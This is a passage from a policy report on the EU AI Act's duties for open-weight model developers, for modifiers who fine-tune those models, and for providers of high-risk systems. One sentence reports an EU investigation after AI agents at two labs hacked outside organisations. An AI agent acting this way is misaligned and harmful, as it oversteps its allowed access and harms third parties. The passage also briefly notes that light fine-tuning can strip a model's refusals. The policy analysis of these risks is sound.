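If V4-Pro is below the threshold and its licence qualifies for the open-source exemption, DeepSeek must produce a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. If V4-Pro is above the threshold, DeepSeek must also notify the Commission, appoint a representative, write the technical documentation and do all the safety work Article 55 requires. It could then try to rebut the presumption by arguing that V4-Pro trails the frontier. DeepSeek's own report puts the model three to six months behind in reasoning, and the American government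 evaluation put it about eight months behind overall. Moonshot could hardly make the same argument for K3.1 Pro, which came second on a leading index. The smaller DeepSeek model, V4-Flash, is well below the threshold at about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

Outsiders cannot determine whether V4-Pro exceeds the compute threshold, and most developers publish less than DeepSeek. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), points out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. It calls for the EU to build the capacity to check their claims about compute and test results. The Commission can already demand these figures, and it can designate a model below the threshold if the model is capable enough. For a model this close to the threshold, the Commission would probably learn more from testing the downloaded weights than from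 another estimate of the compute.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The 2026 Omnibus postponed other parts of the Act but did not affect these enforcement powers, as the law firm WSGR noted. The AI Office can now demand information, evaluate a model, and order a provider to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes these as successive steps. Before ordering measures, the office can open a formal dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make the provider's promises in that dialogue legally binding.

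The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage matters only for companies with a turnover above €500 million. Providers also risk fines for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. Collecting a fine from a Chinese developer without European assets would be difficult, though a developer that sells API access in the EU could lose that business.

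According to a European Commission FAQ, the AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and uses its formal powers when those are not enough. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler adds that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55.

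Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the requests in Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. These companies had not published a training-data summary or had not answered informal questions. Some developers of the most advanced models also received safety questions about how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. Theft and monitoring are much more relevant to closed models, since an open-weight developer gives its model away and cannot see most of its use.

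Virkkunen did not name the recipients. Meta and Mistral, which have both published open-weight models, did not immediately tell Euractiv whether the Commission had contacted them. The Chinese outlet Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) reports that the recipients came from different regions and included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. By mid-September, the Commission had not confirmed that OpenAI or Anthropic was among them. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the requests went mainly to companies not already talking to the AI Office.

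The copyright questions went to more than 30 recipients from several regions, so some open-weight developers probably had to answer them, possibly including Chinese ones. But as of early December 2026, there was no public confirmation that the AI Office had questioned any particular developer about an open-weight model. There was also no public record of an open-weight developer notifying the Commission of a systemic-risk model, or of the Commission designating an open-weight model as one. Moonshot may have notified the Commission of K3 privately. If it has not, and K3 is above the threshold, Moonshot is already in breach.

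The publicly known safety cases concern closed models. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked outside organisations. In November, Uuk reported that the Commission had asked both companies for more details about the incidents and what they had changed in response. According to Cornelißen, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing two closed models in September, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

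This focus is understandable after a summer of incidents at closed developers, and the AI Office has few people to spare. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a *New York Times* count of about 40 people in the office's AI safety unit, up from 36 in July. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 by 2030, according to Christoph. But a small team could do the most with open models if it lacks a company's cooperation, because it can download them and start testing.

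### What a recall could achieve

On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall AI models in extreme cases. The developer of a closed model can switch it off for European customers. The Act defines a recall of an AI system as getting it returned, taking it out of service or disabling it, and a developer can do none of these to a model file on somebody else's computer.

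If the Commission ordered a recall of K3, Moonshot could close its app and API to Europeans and delete the weights from its Hugging Face page. It could also ask hubs to remove other copies and altered versions, and tell its commercial customers to stop using the model. The insurer in Lyon would probably comply, because continuing to use a recalled model would expose it to lawsuits. Someone using a private copy for fraud would have no such reason to stop. The Commission would address the order to Moonshot as the provider, so forcing hosts and other businesses to act would require separate powers.

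The Commission could achieve more by acting before the weights are public. Moonshot published K3's weights six days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, but its staged release of K3.1 Pro in the autumn gave the AI Office time to demand test results or seek a restriction while Moonshot still controlled every copy. Even then, an EU order could directly restrict only what Moonshot supplied in the EU. Unless Moonshot cared enough about its European business to delay the release worldwide, it could have published the weights elsewhere, and Europeans could have obtained a copy from there.

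## When fine-tuning makes someone legally responsible for a model

The EU can enforce its rules much more easily against a firm in Lyon that fine-tunes an open model than against a developer in China. But the AI Act does not specify when changing someone else's model makes a person its provider. A recital, which explains the law but is not a rule, states only that developers can modify or fine-tune general-purpose models into new ones. The European Commission has filled the gap with a rule of thumb based on compute, which exempts nearly everyone who fine-tunes today.

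### The one-third rule

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than one third of the original model's training compute for the modification as an indication of such a change. The rule does not cover the original developer or contractors who fine-tune on its behalf.

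Many modifiers cannot know the original model's training compute because most developers do not publish the number of training tokens. If they cannot estimate it either, they use a third of a legal threshold instead. This is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model (a third of 10^25) and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model (a third of 10^23).

Oddly, the fallback is a hundred times stricter for models that the Commission considers less dangerous. The Montreal group would reach the threshold by training K3 on about 5.3 trillion tokens if K3 is a systemic-risk model, but on only 53 billion if it is not. A modifier who doesn't know how a model is classified cannot tell which figure applies.

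The Commission justifies the one-third rule on the grounds that such a large change probably alters the model's behavior enough that authorities and product builders need new documentation. The modifier has probably also used a lot of new data, which raises copyright questions. The threshold is relative because training on the same data takes more compute in a larger model, so a fixed number of FLOP would make a modest change to a large model look more significant than a bigger change to a small one.

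A modifier who crosses the threshold has narrower duties than the original provider. The technical documentation need only describe the modification, and the copyright policy and training summary need only cover the data used for it. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, unless the open-source exemption applies.

If the original model poses systemic risk, the Commission presumes that a modified version that crosses the threshold does too, so the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full safety duties. These duties would be very demanding for a small firm, but it is unlikely to cross the threshold. The Commission expects few modifiers to cross it for now and calls the rule primarily forward-looking.

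### A worked example

Take an open model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, that a firm fine-tunes on 100 million tokens of its own:

- original training: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP;
- one third of that: 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP;
- fine-tuning: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^8 = 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP.

The fine-tuning falls below the threshold by a factor of 50,000. Both calculations use the same number of parameters, so the rule in effect compares token counts, and the firm would have to fine-tune on 5 trillion tokens to become a provider. Even if it had to use the fallback figure, it would fall short by a factor of about 7,000.

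Even much smaller changes can make the model more dangerous. Fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples can damage a model's safety training. At 500 tokens each, one pass through them takes 2.4 × 10^15 FLOP, one hundred-millionth of the threshold. But a company that trained the model on another 5 trillion tokens of ordinary text would reach the threshold even if every refusal still worked, because compute measures the amount of training, which is a poor guide to whether the result is safe.

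However, the one-third figure is only an indication. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test is still whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk changed significantly, so other modifications could qualify. The Commission could therefore argue that someone who deliberately removes K3's refusals has significantly changed its systemic risk and become a provider. The modifier could reply that the guidelines treat safeguards as a way of managing a model's risk, and that the model's capabilities have not changed.

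Many people who remove a model's refusals would not count as providers, because a provider is someone who places a model on the market. A fraudster who alters a private copy has not supplied it to anyone, and a hobbyist who uploads an altered model for free may not be acting commercially.

### Who answers for smaller changes

If the Montreal group is not the provider of its claims model, it isn't obvious who is. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, concludes that responsibility implicitly stays with the original provider, even though that company did not make the change. The Act does not require modifiers to tell the original provider what they changed. Orrick therefore suggests that providers use their licences to demand reports, audit rights and compensation for fines.

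This could work for a closed model with paying customers, but Moonshot does not know that the Montreal group exists. The more conditions an open-weight developer puts in its licence, the more likely it is to lose the open-source exemption. In practice, small changes to an open model may go undocumented, even if they give it new biases or remove its refusals.

Selling a model under a new name might also make someone its provider. Orrick reads the EU's general guide to product rules this way, and Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, reach a similar conclusion by analogy with the Act's rules for high-risk systems. People who publish a fine-tuned version of an open model usually rename it, so this rule would turn thousands of them into providers, whereas the Commission expects there to be few. The rule would also be easy to avoid, since Hacker and Holweg think an invented name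 such as "UnicornGPT" would be enough, as long as it did not suggest that the firm had helped to develop the model.

### Counting synthetic data and reinforcement learning

The one-third rule also depends on which computations count, and the Commission defines training compute in two ways. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it means the compute that directly contributes to adjusting the weights. For a systemic-risk model, it means the cumulative compute used in training, including the compute used to generate synthetic data (text written by a model for use in training) unless that data is public. Discarded data counts too, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100.

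Developers may leave out the compute they spend on evaluations, on failed experiments, and on training reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning.

The guidelines do not mention the attempts at a task that a model generates during reinforcement learning. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If a modifier generates 100 attempts of equal length and trains on ten of them, generation accounts for 200 of every 260 operations, so counting generation more than quadruples the total.

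These attempts resemble private synthetic data, so the natural reading is that they count for systemic-risk models. The narrower definition for ordinary models seems to exclude them. The difference hardly matters for small projects. If the firm with the 8-billion-parameter model generated a billion tokens and trained on 100 million of them, its total compute, including generation, would still be less than one ten-thousandth of the threshold.

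The one-third rule could matter for large modifications. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that later training, including reinforcement learning, may have made up 40% of the total compute used for OpenAI's o1. That is two-thirds as much as the initial training, so an outside company that had done this work would have easily crossed the threshold. If more companies train other developers' models with reinforcement learning on this scale, the rule will start to have an effect.

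### Staying below a compute threshold

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines ways to make a model more capable without crossing a legal threshold. It focuses mainly on a US executive order that has since been revoked, but also discusses the EU. For fine-tuning, it proposes a threshold of 15% of the original compute, less than half the Commission's threshold.

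They derive it from a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's prediction error to its training compute. They estimate that the error varies by about 1% by chance, so they treat a 2% reduction as the smallest reliable improvement. According to the formula, this requires

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the original compute, or 14.4% more, which they round up to 15%. By the same formula, one third more compute reduces the error by about 4%. The Commission's threshold is therefore roughly twice the smallest improvement that Pistillo and Villalobos consider detectable.

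This gives 15% a clearer justification than one third, but only as a measure of general ability. Pistillo and Villalobos report that fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the compute used for initial training, and mention one method that drastically improved models with 0.1% to 1%. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research on improvements made after training, such as better prompts and tools, most of which raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. A 15% threshold would miss nearly all of these modifications, so lowering the percentage would not solve the main problem.

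Modifiers can also stay below the threshold by dividing the work. Orrick notes that the guidelines do not specify whether successive changes by the same modifier add up, and advises firms to keep a running total. Pistillo and Villalobos would add up all instalments. Neither approach deals with different modifiers working in sequence. If one firm adds 30% to a model's training and another adds 30% more, the final model has had over 50% more training than the original, but neither firm has crossed the threshold.

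According to Hacker and Holweg, the consultation draft of the guidelines contained a partial remedy, under which a modifier would also have become a provider by taking a model's total compute past 10^25 FLOP for the first time. The final section on modifiers does not include this, so someone could probably push DeepSeek-V4-Pro past 10^25 FLOP with only about 3% more compute and not meet the one-third criterion.

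Distillation takes less compute than any other way of passing abilities from one model to another. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a small model that learned from a 7-billion-parameter teacher with 50 times less compute. They suggest that regulators judging such models allow for compute savings of up to a factor of ten. Under the Commission's rules, a firm that fine-tunes a small open model on K3's answers need not count any of the compute Moonshot used for K3. Hacker and Holweg would generally treat the result as a new model, with the firm as its provider.

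### Judging a change by its effects

An alternative is to judge a modification by its effects. Hacker and Holweg, a law professor and a professor of operations management, keep the one-third rule but add a second test, which they call consequence scanning. The modifier assesses how the changed model could fail, how likely each failure is, whom it would hurt and how badly. If the modifier finds a major new risk, they become a provider, however little compute the change took.

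If someone fine-tuned a chatbot model on hate speech, nobody would have to evaluate the resulting model or reduce its risks. The original provider would not have made the change, the fine-tuning would be far below the threshold for legal responsibility, and a chatbot is not normally a high-risk system under the Act.

Their test also covers changes that involve no training. They think a system that searches a company's ordinary files would rarely need new model-level duties, but one that searches a nuclear regulator's files might. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, object that the first question is whether a change affected the model at all. They define a model as the trained parameters and the architecture needed to run them, and a system as one or more models together with an interface and other components, such as stored instructions or a searchable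 database. They count an adapter, a small set of additional trained weights attached to a model, as part of the model.

| Change | More than a third of the compute? | Provider under Hacker and Holweg's test? | Part changed, by Sun and colleagues' definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New standing instructions (a system prompt) | No training | Only if they create a major risk | System |
| Search over ordinary company files | No training | No | System |
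| Search over nuclear-safety files | No training | Yes, if the scan finds a major risk | System |
| Brief fine-tuning on curated industrial data | No | Usually not | Model |
| Brief fine-tuning on biased data | No | Yes | Model |
| Removing refusals by altering the weights | Almost never | Yes | Model |
| Reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback | Possibly | Yes, unless tests show that the risk is unchanged | Model |

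Sun and colleagues' distinction clarifies who did what, but not who caused the danger. In a case they describe, a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion app built on another company's language model, of producing obscene material for profit. The developers argued that the model could already write such content, but the court focused on the instructions, safety settings and design they had added around it. These additions changed the model's behaviour enough to make the developers criminally responsible, even though they had not modified the model itself.

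This suggests that model-level duties should apply to changes in a model's weights, and that other law should cover what people build around the model. Hacker and Holweg come close to this view. They consider ordinary liability more suitable than model rules in their example of a maintenance assistant that relies on outdated manuals and endangers workers.

Deciding how much change should make the modifier responsible remains difficult. Sun and colleagues say that Hacker and Holweg only shift the uncertainty to the meaning of "substantial", and admit that their own definitions do not settle it either. They also describe Pacchiardi and colleagues' proposal to measure changes in a model's behaviour directly or through proxies. Open weights make such measurements easier because anyone can test the original and modified models side by side. If only the modified version helps with a cyberattack,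 the modifier probably caused the problem.

The consequences of failing the test are a more serious difficulty. If the Montreal group found that its claims model had lost K3's refusals, Hacker and Holweg's reading could make the group responsible for all the safety duties of a systemic-risk provider. Most research groups could not fulfil those duties, and a group that feared this result might prefer not to test. Hacker and Holweg see this problem with an all-or-nothing status and recommend that the EU create an intermediate category, in which people who make substantial changes must carry out a proportionate risk evaluation and others need only a brief internal analysis and some documentation. The EU could apply these lighter duties to much smaller modifications without driving small firms away.

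### The case for a high threshold

The one-third rule is crude, but a firm can apply it before training. It requires two compute estimates and no safety tests, and a regulator can check the arithmetic. A test based on the effects of fine-tuning can be applied only after the firm has changed the model, and competent evaluators may disagree about the result.

The number of modifiers is another reason for caution. Williams and colleagues noted in early 2025 that Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. If even one in a hundred required a file with the AI Office, the Office's safety unit of about 40 people would have 9,000 files to read. Williams and colleagues warn that the burden of such requirements falls hardest on small firms and could increase market concentration.

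A high threshold protects these firms fairly reliably. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that training with 10^26 FLOP costs around $100 million. At that rate, a third of the compute used to train the 8-billion-parameter model would cost about $240,000, and fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens would cost about $5. A threshold low enough to include the $5 project would include almost everyone who fine-tunes a model.

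Uncertainty about whether a company is a provider under the Act can be expensive, even if the company concludes that it isn't one. Endal and colleagues describe Unique AI, a Swiss company that builds AI agents for banks and insurers by adding instructions and searches to existing models without changing their weights. It still researched the Act in depth and paid for a legal opinion before concluding that it was not a provider. Another firm, which sold chatbots built on GPT-4, reached the same conclusion but kept technical documentation anyway.

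The argument about burdens is weaker for ordinary models. Endal and colleagues, who advise or run businesses that use AI, consider the basic duties manageable because the duties cover only the modification and firms usually need the required documents for other purposes. The safety duties for systemic-risk models would be disproportionate for a small modifier. It would be reasonable to keep the high threshold for those duties and require a short record and a repeat of basic safety tests from anyone who sells a modified model.

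### Duties on the modifier

Williams and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, compare three responses to risky modifications: direct duties on modifiers, duties on upstream developers to limit what modifiers can do, and softer tools such as liability and guidance. They recommend starting with guidance, then adding upstream duties, and imposing direct duties on a small group of modifiers if these are not enough. They assume that governments will regulate upstream developers anyway. This assumption is more realistic for the EU than for Canada, whose government has little power over Moonshot.

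One proposal bases direct duties mainly on changes to safeguards. The duties would apply to anyone who modifies an already regulated model and intentionally or knowingly makes a significant change to its safeguards. They would also apply to anyone who modifies such a model and has other reasons to expect an unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the upstream developer or a large gain in a dangerous skill. These people would have to register and show either that the risk is still acceptable or that they have reduced it, for example by using the model only in a restricted environment.

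If Canada adopted this rule, it would first need to list the models it regulates or borrow the EU's classification. A security company in Vancouver could then remove K3's refusals to analyse malicious code, register, and keep the altered model on its own network. A hobbyist who wanted to upload the same version to a public hub could hardly comply, because nobody can restrict a model's use after it is published. In effect, Canada would ban its residents from publishing such models but still allow defensive work.

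The rule would not stop Canadians from downloading an equivalent version made abroad, and the fraudster with a private copy would not register. The rule would also miss the Montreal group if the group never tested its model and so did not know the refusals were gone. A duty to repeat safety tests before publication would close this gap. Williams and colleagues say that a modifier with the weights may be better able to find and fix problems than one who works through an API, so the group is in a good position to do this. But a modifier can rely on the original developer's safety analysis only if there is one, and a foreign developer may not have published it.

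The case for acting now is not overwhelming. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified examples of modified models causing harm, partly because it is hard to prove that the modification caused the harm. They recommend that governments investigate whether harmful incidents involved modified models before imposing direct duties. Registration alone would help with these investigations and would place little burden on the people who register.

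### Duties on the upstream developer

Placing duties on the upstream developer is attractive because one company can protect everyone who uses its model. But Williams and colleagues say that many of the measures they list would be impractical for open models. The table shows how the listed measures would apply to a foreign developer that has published its weights.

| Duty on the upstream developer | What remains once the weights are public |
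|---|---|
| Test how modifications could raise the risk | Fully possible before release |
| Leave a safety margin for likely modifications | Possible before release, by holding back a model that is too close to a danger level |
| Tell modifiers about capabilities and limits | Fully possible |
| Forbid risky changes in the licence | Possible on paper, but hard to enforce against unknown users |
| Monitor fine-tuning and report violations | Only on the developer's own service |
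| Limit the amount or type of fine-tuning | Only on the developer's own service |
| Check who modifiers are | Possible for official downloads, but not for copies passed on |

A foreign government can get a developer to test modified versions of its model before release only if the developer wants to do business in that government's market. The EU has some chance of this, and if Moonshot tested a modified K3 to satisfy the EU's AI Office, Canadians would benefit too. Canada alone would probably achieve more by running such tests itself after release.

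If modifiers have no duties, upstream developers also have a way around theirs. Williams and colleagues point out that a developer could set up a separate company to do fine-tuning that it is not allowed to do itself. They suggest that the law could look at who has economic control over the work, but this would be difficult to establish for a foreign group.

### Liability and guidance

Liability law doesn't require a list of dangerous modifications. If the Montreal group's model wrongly rejects claims and the insurer relies on it, the people affected can sue companies in Canada, and a court can ask whether each took reasonable care. The group, the Toronto firm and the insurer therefore have a reason to test the model. Moonshot has much less reason because it has no assets in Canada, and the threat of a lawsuit does not deter an anonymous uploader.

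Injured people also have to prove what went wrong. Williams and colleagues note that these people usually know much less than the developer about how the model works. Open weights reduce this disadvantage a little, because an independent expert can run the same case through the original K3 and the modified version if the group has kept a copy of what it supplied. A government could therefore help by requiring commercial modifiers to keep a copy of each version they sell. For attacks on hospitals or power grids, however, compensation is a poor substitute for prevention, and few modifiers could pay it.

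Voluntary guidance is the quickest option, since it needs no new law. Williams and colleagues would advise modifiers to choose well-documented models, record their changes, and reassess the risk if they suspect it has risen. They would also advise consulting the upstream developer, which is less realistic when thousands of strangers have downloaded its model. People who remove refusals on purpose will ignore such advice. The Montreal group has no reason to ignore it, and might need only a short official guide on which safety tests to repeat after fine-tuning. Courts could also consider the guide when deciding what counts as reasonable care, so a firm that ignored it would be taking a legal risk even though it was voluntary.

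## Duties on businesses that build and deploy AI systems

Under the AI Act, a firm that spends $5 fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter open model takes on no duties for the model itself. But if it sells the result as a tool for ranking job applicants, it takes on some of the Act's heaviest duties, because the Act also regulates AI products by what they are used for. Regulation by use applies in the same way whether the model is open or closed, foreign or domestic. It suits middle powers because most of the businesses it covers have offices, customers or contracts in the regulating country.

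### Providers and deployers of AI systems

The AI Act treats a model as a component and regulates the finished product, the AI system, separately. The system's provider is whoever develops it and sells it or starts using it under their own name. In the earlier example, the Toronto firm is the provider of the claims product and the insurer in Lyon is the deployer. The provider's location doesn't matter because Article 2 covers anyone who places a system on the EU market (as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

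National authorities supervise most systems. The AI Office supervises those built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, with exceptions for areas such as regulated products and banking. It would therefore supervise Moonshot's own chat app, but a French authority would normally supervise a French company's product built on Moonshot's weights. As more businesses build on other companies' open models, the Act depends more on 27 sets of national regulators.

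### High-risk uses

An AI system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do. Or it can have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers parts of biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration and the courts.

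For insurance, the list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, but not claims. The Toronto firm's claims product is therefore probably not high-risk, although a wrongly refused claim can seriously harm a family. The list also includes tools that filter job applications or evaluate candidates.

A listed system can still qualify for an exception if it poses no significant risk and does only a minor job, such as a narrow procedural task. The law firm Paul Weiss reports that the European Commission interprets this exception narrowly in its draft guidelines. A system that profiles people can never qualify, and an AI agent must qualify as a whole. Software that only books interviews might qualify, but a tool that scores applicants would not. A provider that relies on the exception must document its reasoning and register the system. The newsletter EU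 AI Regulation Decoded gave the end of 2026 as the target for the final guidelines.

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, write technical documentation, and build in logging and human oversight. The system must be appropriately accurate, robust and secure. The provider of a recruitment tool assesses its own compliance, then registers the tool in an EU database. After the sale, it must monitor how the tool performs and report serious incidents.

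Deployers have fewer duties. An employer must follow the provider's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell workers and applicants that it is using the system. Public bodies and some private deployers, such as banks that score borrowers, must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they start using the system. Uuk reports that the European Commission has published a draft template for this assessment, which deployers will have to use once it is final.

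The maximum fine for breaching most of these duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower figure applies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended this concession to somewhat larger firms, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as having fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets. These firms may also use a simplified form for their technical documentation.

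### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50 duties to disclose and mark AI output |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of output by generative systems already on the market before August |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment |
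| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

The European Union justified the delay mainly by citing missing technical standards and unprepared national authorities. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act, so without standards, companies have to work out for themselves what "appropriate" accuracy means. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reported only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will begin even if the other standards are late.

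Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that a provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the high-risk duties begin can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for years, at least when private employers use it.

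This gives providers a reason not to update the models in their products. Replacing an old open model with a better one would probably count as a significant design change, and extensive retraining might too. A provider could avoid the new duties by continuing to sell a tool with a 2027 model in 2030, even if newer models were more accurate and harder to manipulate.

### How a deployer becomes a provider

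A business can move from the lighter set of duties to the heavier one without selling anything. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the European Commission's online text of the amended provision, lists three ways in which this happens:

- it puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- it substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk;
- it changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

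A supermarket chain that buys a general office assistant and sets it up to rank job applicants has given it a high-risk purpose, and becomes the provider of the resulting system. According to Paul Weiss, configuring or fine-tuning a general-purpose model for an Annex III use can have this effect under the Commission's draft guidelines. No compute threshold applies, so a page of written instructions could be enough, although such instructions would never make the chain the provider of the underlying model.

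An employer that downloads an open model and builds its own ranking tool is a provider even if Article 25 doesn't apply, because it has developed a system and put it into service under its own name. It is also the deployer. Open weights make this easy, and a personnel department may not realise that its internal project needs the same documentation as a commercial product.

The law is less clear about substantial modification. The Act's definition covers changes that the original provider did not plan for in its first assessment and that affect compliance or alter the system's purpose. Routine retraining that the provider described in advance should therefore not count, but an unplanned change of model may. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, published in June 2026 by the Brussels think tank CERRE, noted that the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on this question and on responsibilities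 along the value chain.

When someone else takes over as provider, the original provider must help them. Since the Omnibus, this help expressly includes adequate technical documentation, warnings about known failures and access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. But a general ban in the terms of service may not keep its own product out of the high-risk category. Paul Weiss reports that, under the draft guidelines, a provider must exclude high-risk uses consistently in its documentation, marketing and contracts, so a company cannot advertise its assistant as a tool for sorting CVs and rely on terms that forbid that use.

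### The exemption for open-source systems

Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists the Act's exemptions for open-source software. One of them, Article 2(12), exempts whole systems released under a free and open-source licence unless they are high-risk, fall under a prohibition, or have a function covered by the disclosure and marking rules in Article 50.

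These exceptions remove most of the exemption's value. A company that gives away an open-source recruitment tool has the same duties as one that sells it, and an open-source chatbot must still tell people they are talking to a machine. The exemption still covers software such as spam filters and tools for sorting spare parts, but the Act imposed few duties on those to begin with. The narrow exemption makes sense, since a rejected applicant is no better off if the employer's software was free.

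### A recruitment tool built on an open model

Suppose a firm in Lille takes the 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier calculation, fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens of old job applications, and sells the result to a supermarket chain and a city council. The tool reads applications and scores each candidate.

This is a general-purpose model without systemic risk, so if its licence counts as open-source under the Act, its developer does not have to write documentation for the Lille firm. But the firm is the provider of a high-risk system and, from December 2027, will have to document how that system works, including the model it downloaded.

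Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, another CERRE paper, goes through the high-risk requirements and lists what a provider may need from its suppliers. Applied to the Lille firm, the gaps look like this:

| Requirement | What the firm can do itself | What it may need from the model's developer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Test for foreseeable failures, such as marking down career breaks | Which risks the developer found, and how it tested for and reduced them |
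| Data governance (Article 10) | Check its own job applications for gaps and bias | How the developer selected and checked 15 trillion training tokens |
| Record-keeping (Article 12) | Log every score, because it runs the model | Very little |
| Accuracy, robustness and security (Article 15) | Compare results between groups; try to trick the tool with hidden text in a CV | Weaknesses the developer knows about but has not published |
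| Monitoring and incidents (Articles 72 and 73) | Collect complaints and results from its customers | Incidents in other products that use the model, and planned fixes |

The firm gets the basic information that the exemption requires the developer to publish, along with the public summary of the training content. That summary might show that the training data included millions of web pages about careers, but not whether those pages associated engineering with men or whether the developer checked for this.

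Testing can make up for much of this. The firm could submit the same application thousands of times under male and female names and measure the difference in scores. It could then correct any bias it found without learning where it came from. Schnurr agrees that a provider can in principle test the final system's performance independently, though information from suppliers helps to trace the causes of problems and find weaknesses that tests miss. Article 10's data governance rules are harder to meet because they concern how the training data was chosen and checked, which no test of the finished tool can show. It is also unclear how far a firm that has only fine-tuned a model must account for the data used to train the original.

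On paper, Article 25(4) fills the gap. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the provider will get. Suppliers of open-source tools and components are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. The Omnibus explicitly added AI models to the inputs covered and made breaches punishable by fines. A developer exempt from writing documentation for everyone who builds on its model would therefore seem to need a written agreement with each one that builds a high-risk system.

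This is hardly workable for a model that thousands of strangers have downloaded. Schnurr points out that a provider cannot make an agreement with a supplier it can't identify, or with one that doesn't know its product is being used. He recommends that the duty apply only when the supplier has a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. Information would then pass along the chain from contract to contract. Large suppliers would benefit from this narrow reading, and the paper received support or input from CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, but the practical objection is still sound.

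Under the narrow reading, the developer probably owes the Lille firm nothing, because an open-source licence is at most a general permission to use the model and does not concern a particular recruitment tool. Renting the model from an inference host would help only a little. The firm would have a contract with the host, which could supply logs and security information, but the host would know no more about the training data than anyone else who had downloaded the model.

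The developer could also try to avoid the problem by forbidding high-risk uses in its licence. It might then lose the model-level exemption, because a ban on every use in Annex III, including harmless ones, would be hard to defend as proportionate.

A better solution would be for the developer to publish the information once for everybody. Schnurr suggests public disclosure for material that is neither sensitive nor specific to one customer, and confidential channels for the rest. AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 89* encourages developers of other open-source components to publish model cards, short documents describing how a model was built and tested. The AI Office can also publish voluntary contract terms, and it could write a version for open models that developers attach to the download. Until something like this exists, a careful firm should choose its model partly by the quality of its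 documentation.

Using open weights also gives the Lille firm access to all of its logs, whereas Schnurr notes that providers who reach a model through an API usually cannot see the logs kept by the model's host. The firm's copy of the model stays the same until the firm changes it, so test results from March still apply in June.

The supermarket chain and the city council have their own duties as deployers, and the council must also assess the effect on fundamental rights. If the chain retrains the tool on records of its successful employees, and the firm had not planned for this, the chain may become the provider. The firm would then have to give the chain its documentation, including whatever it had found out about the model.

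### Disclosure and marking

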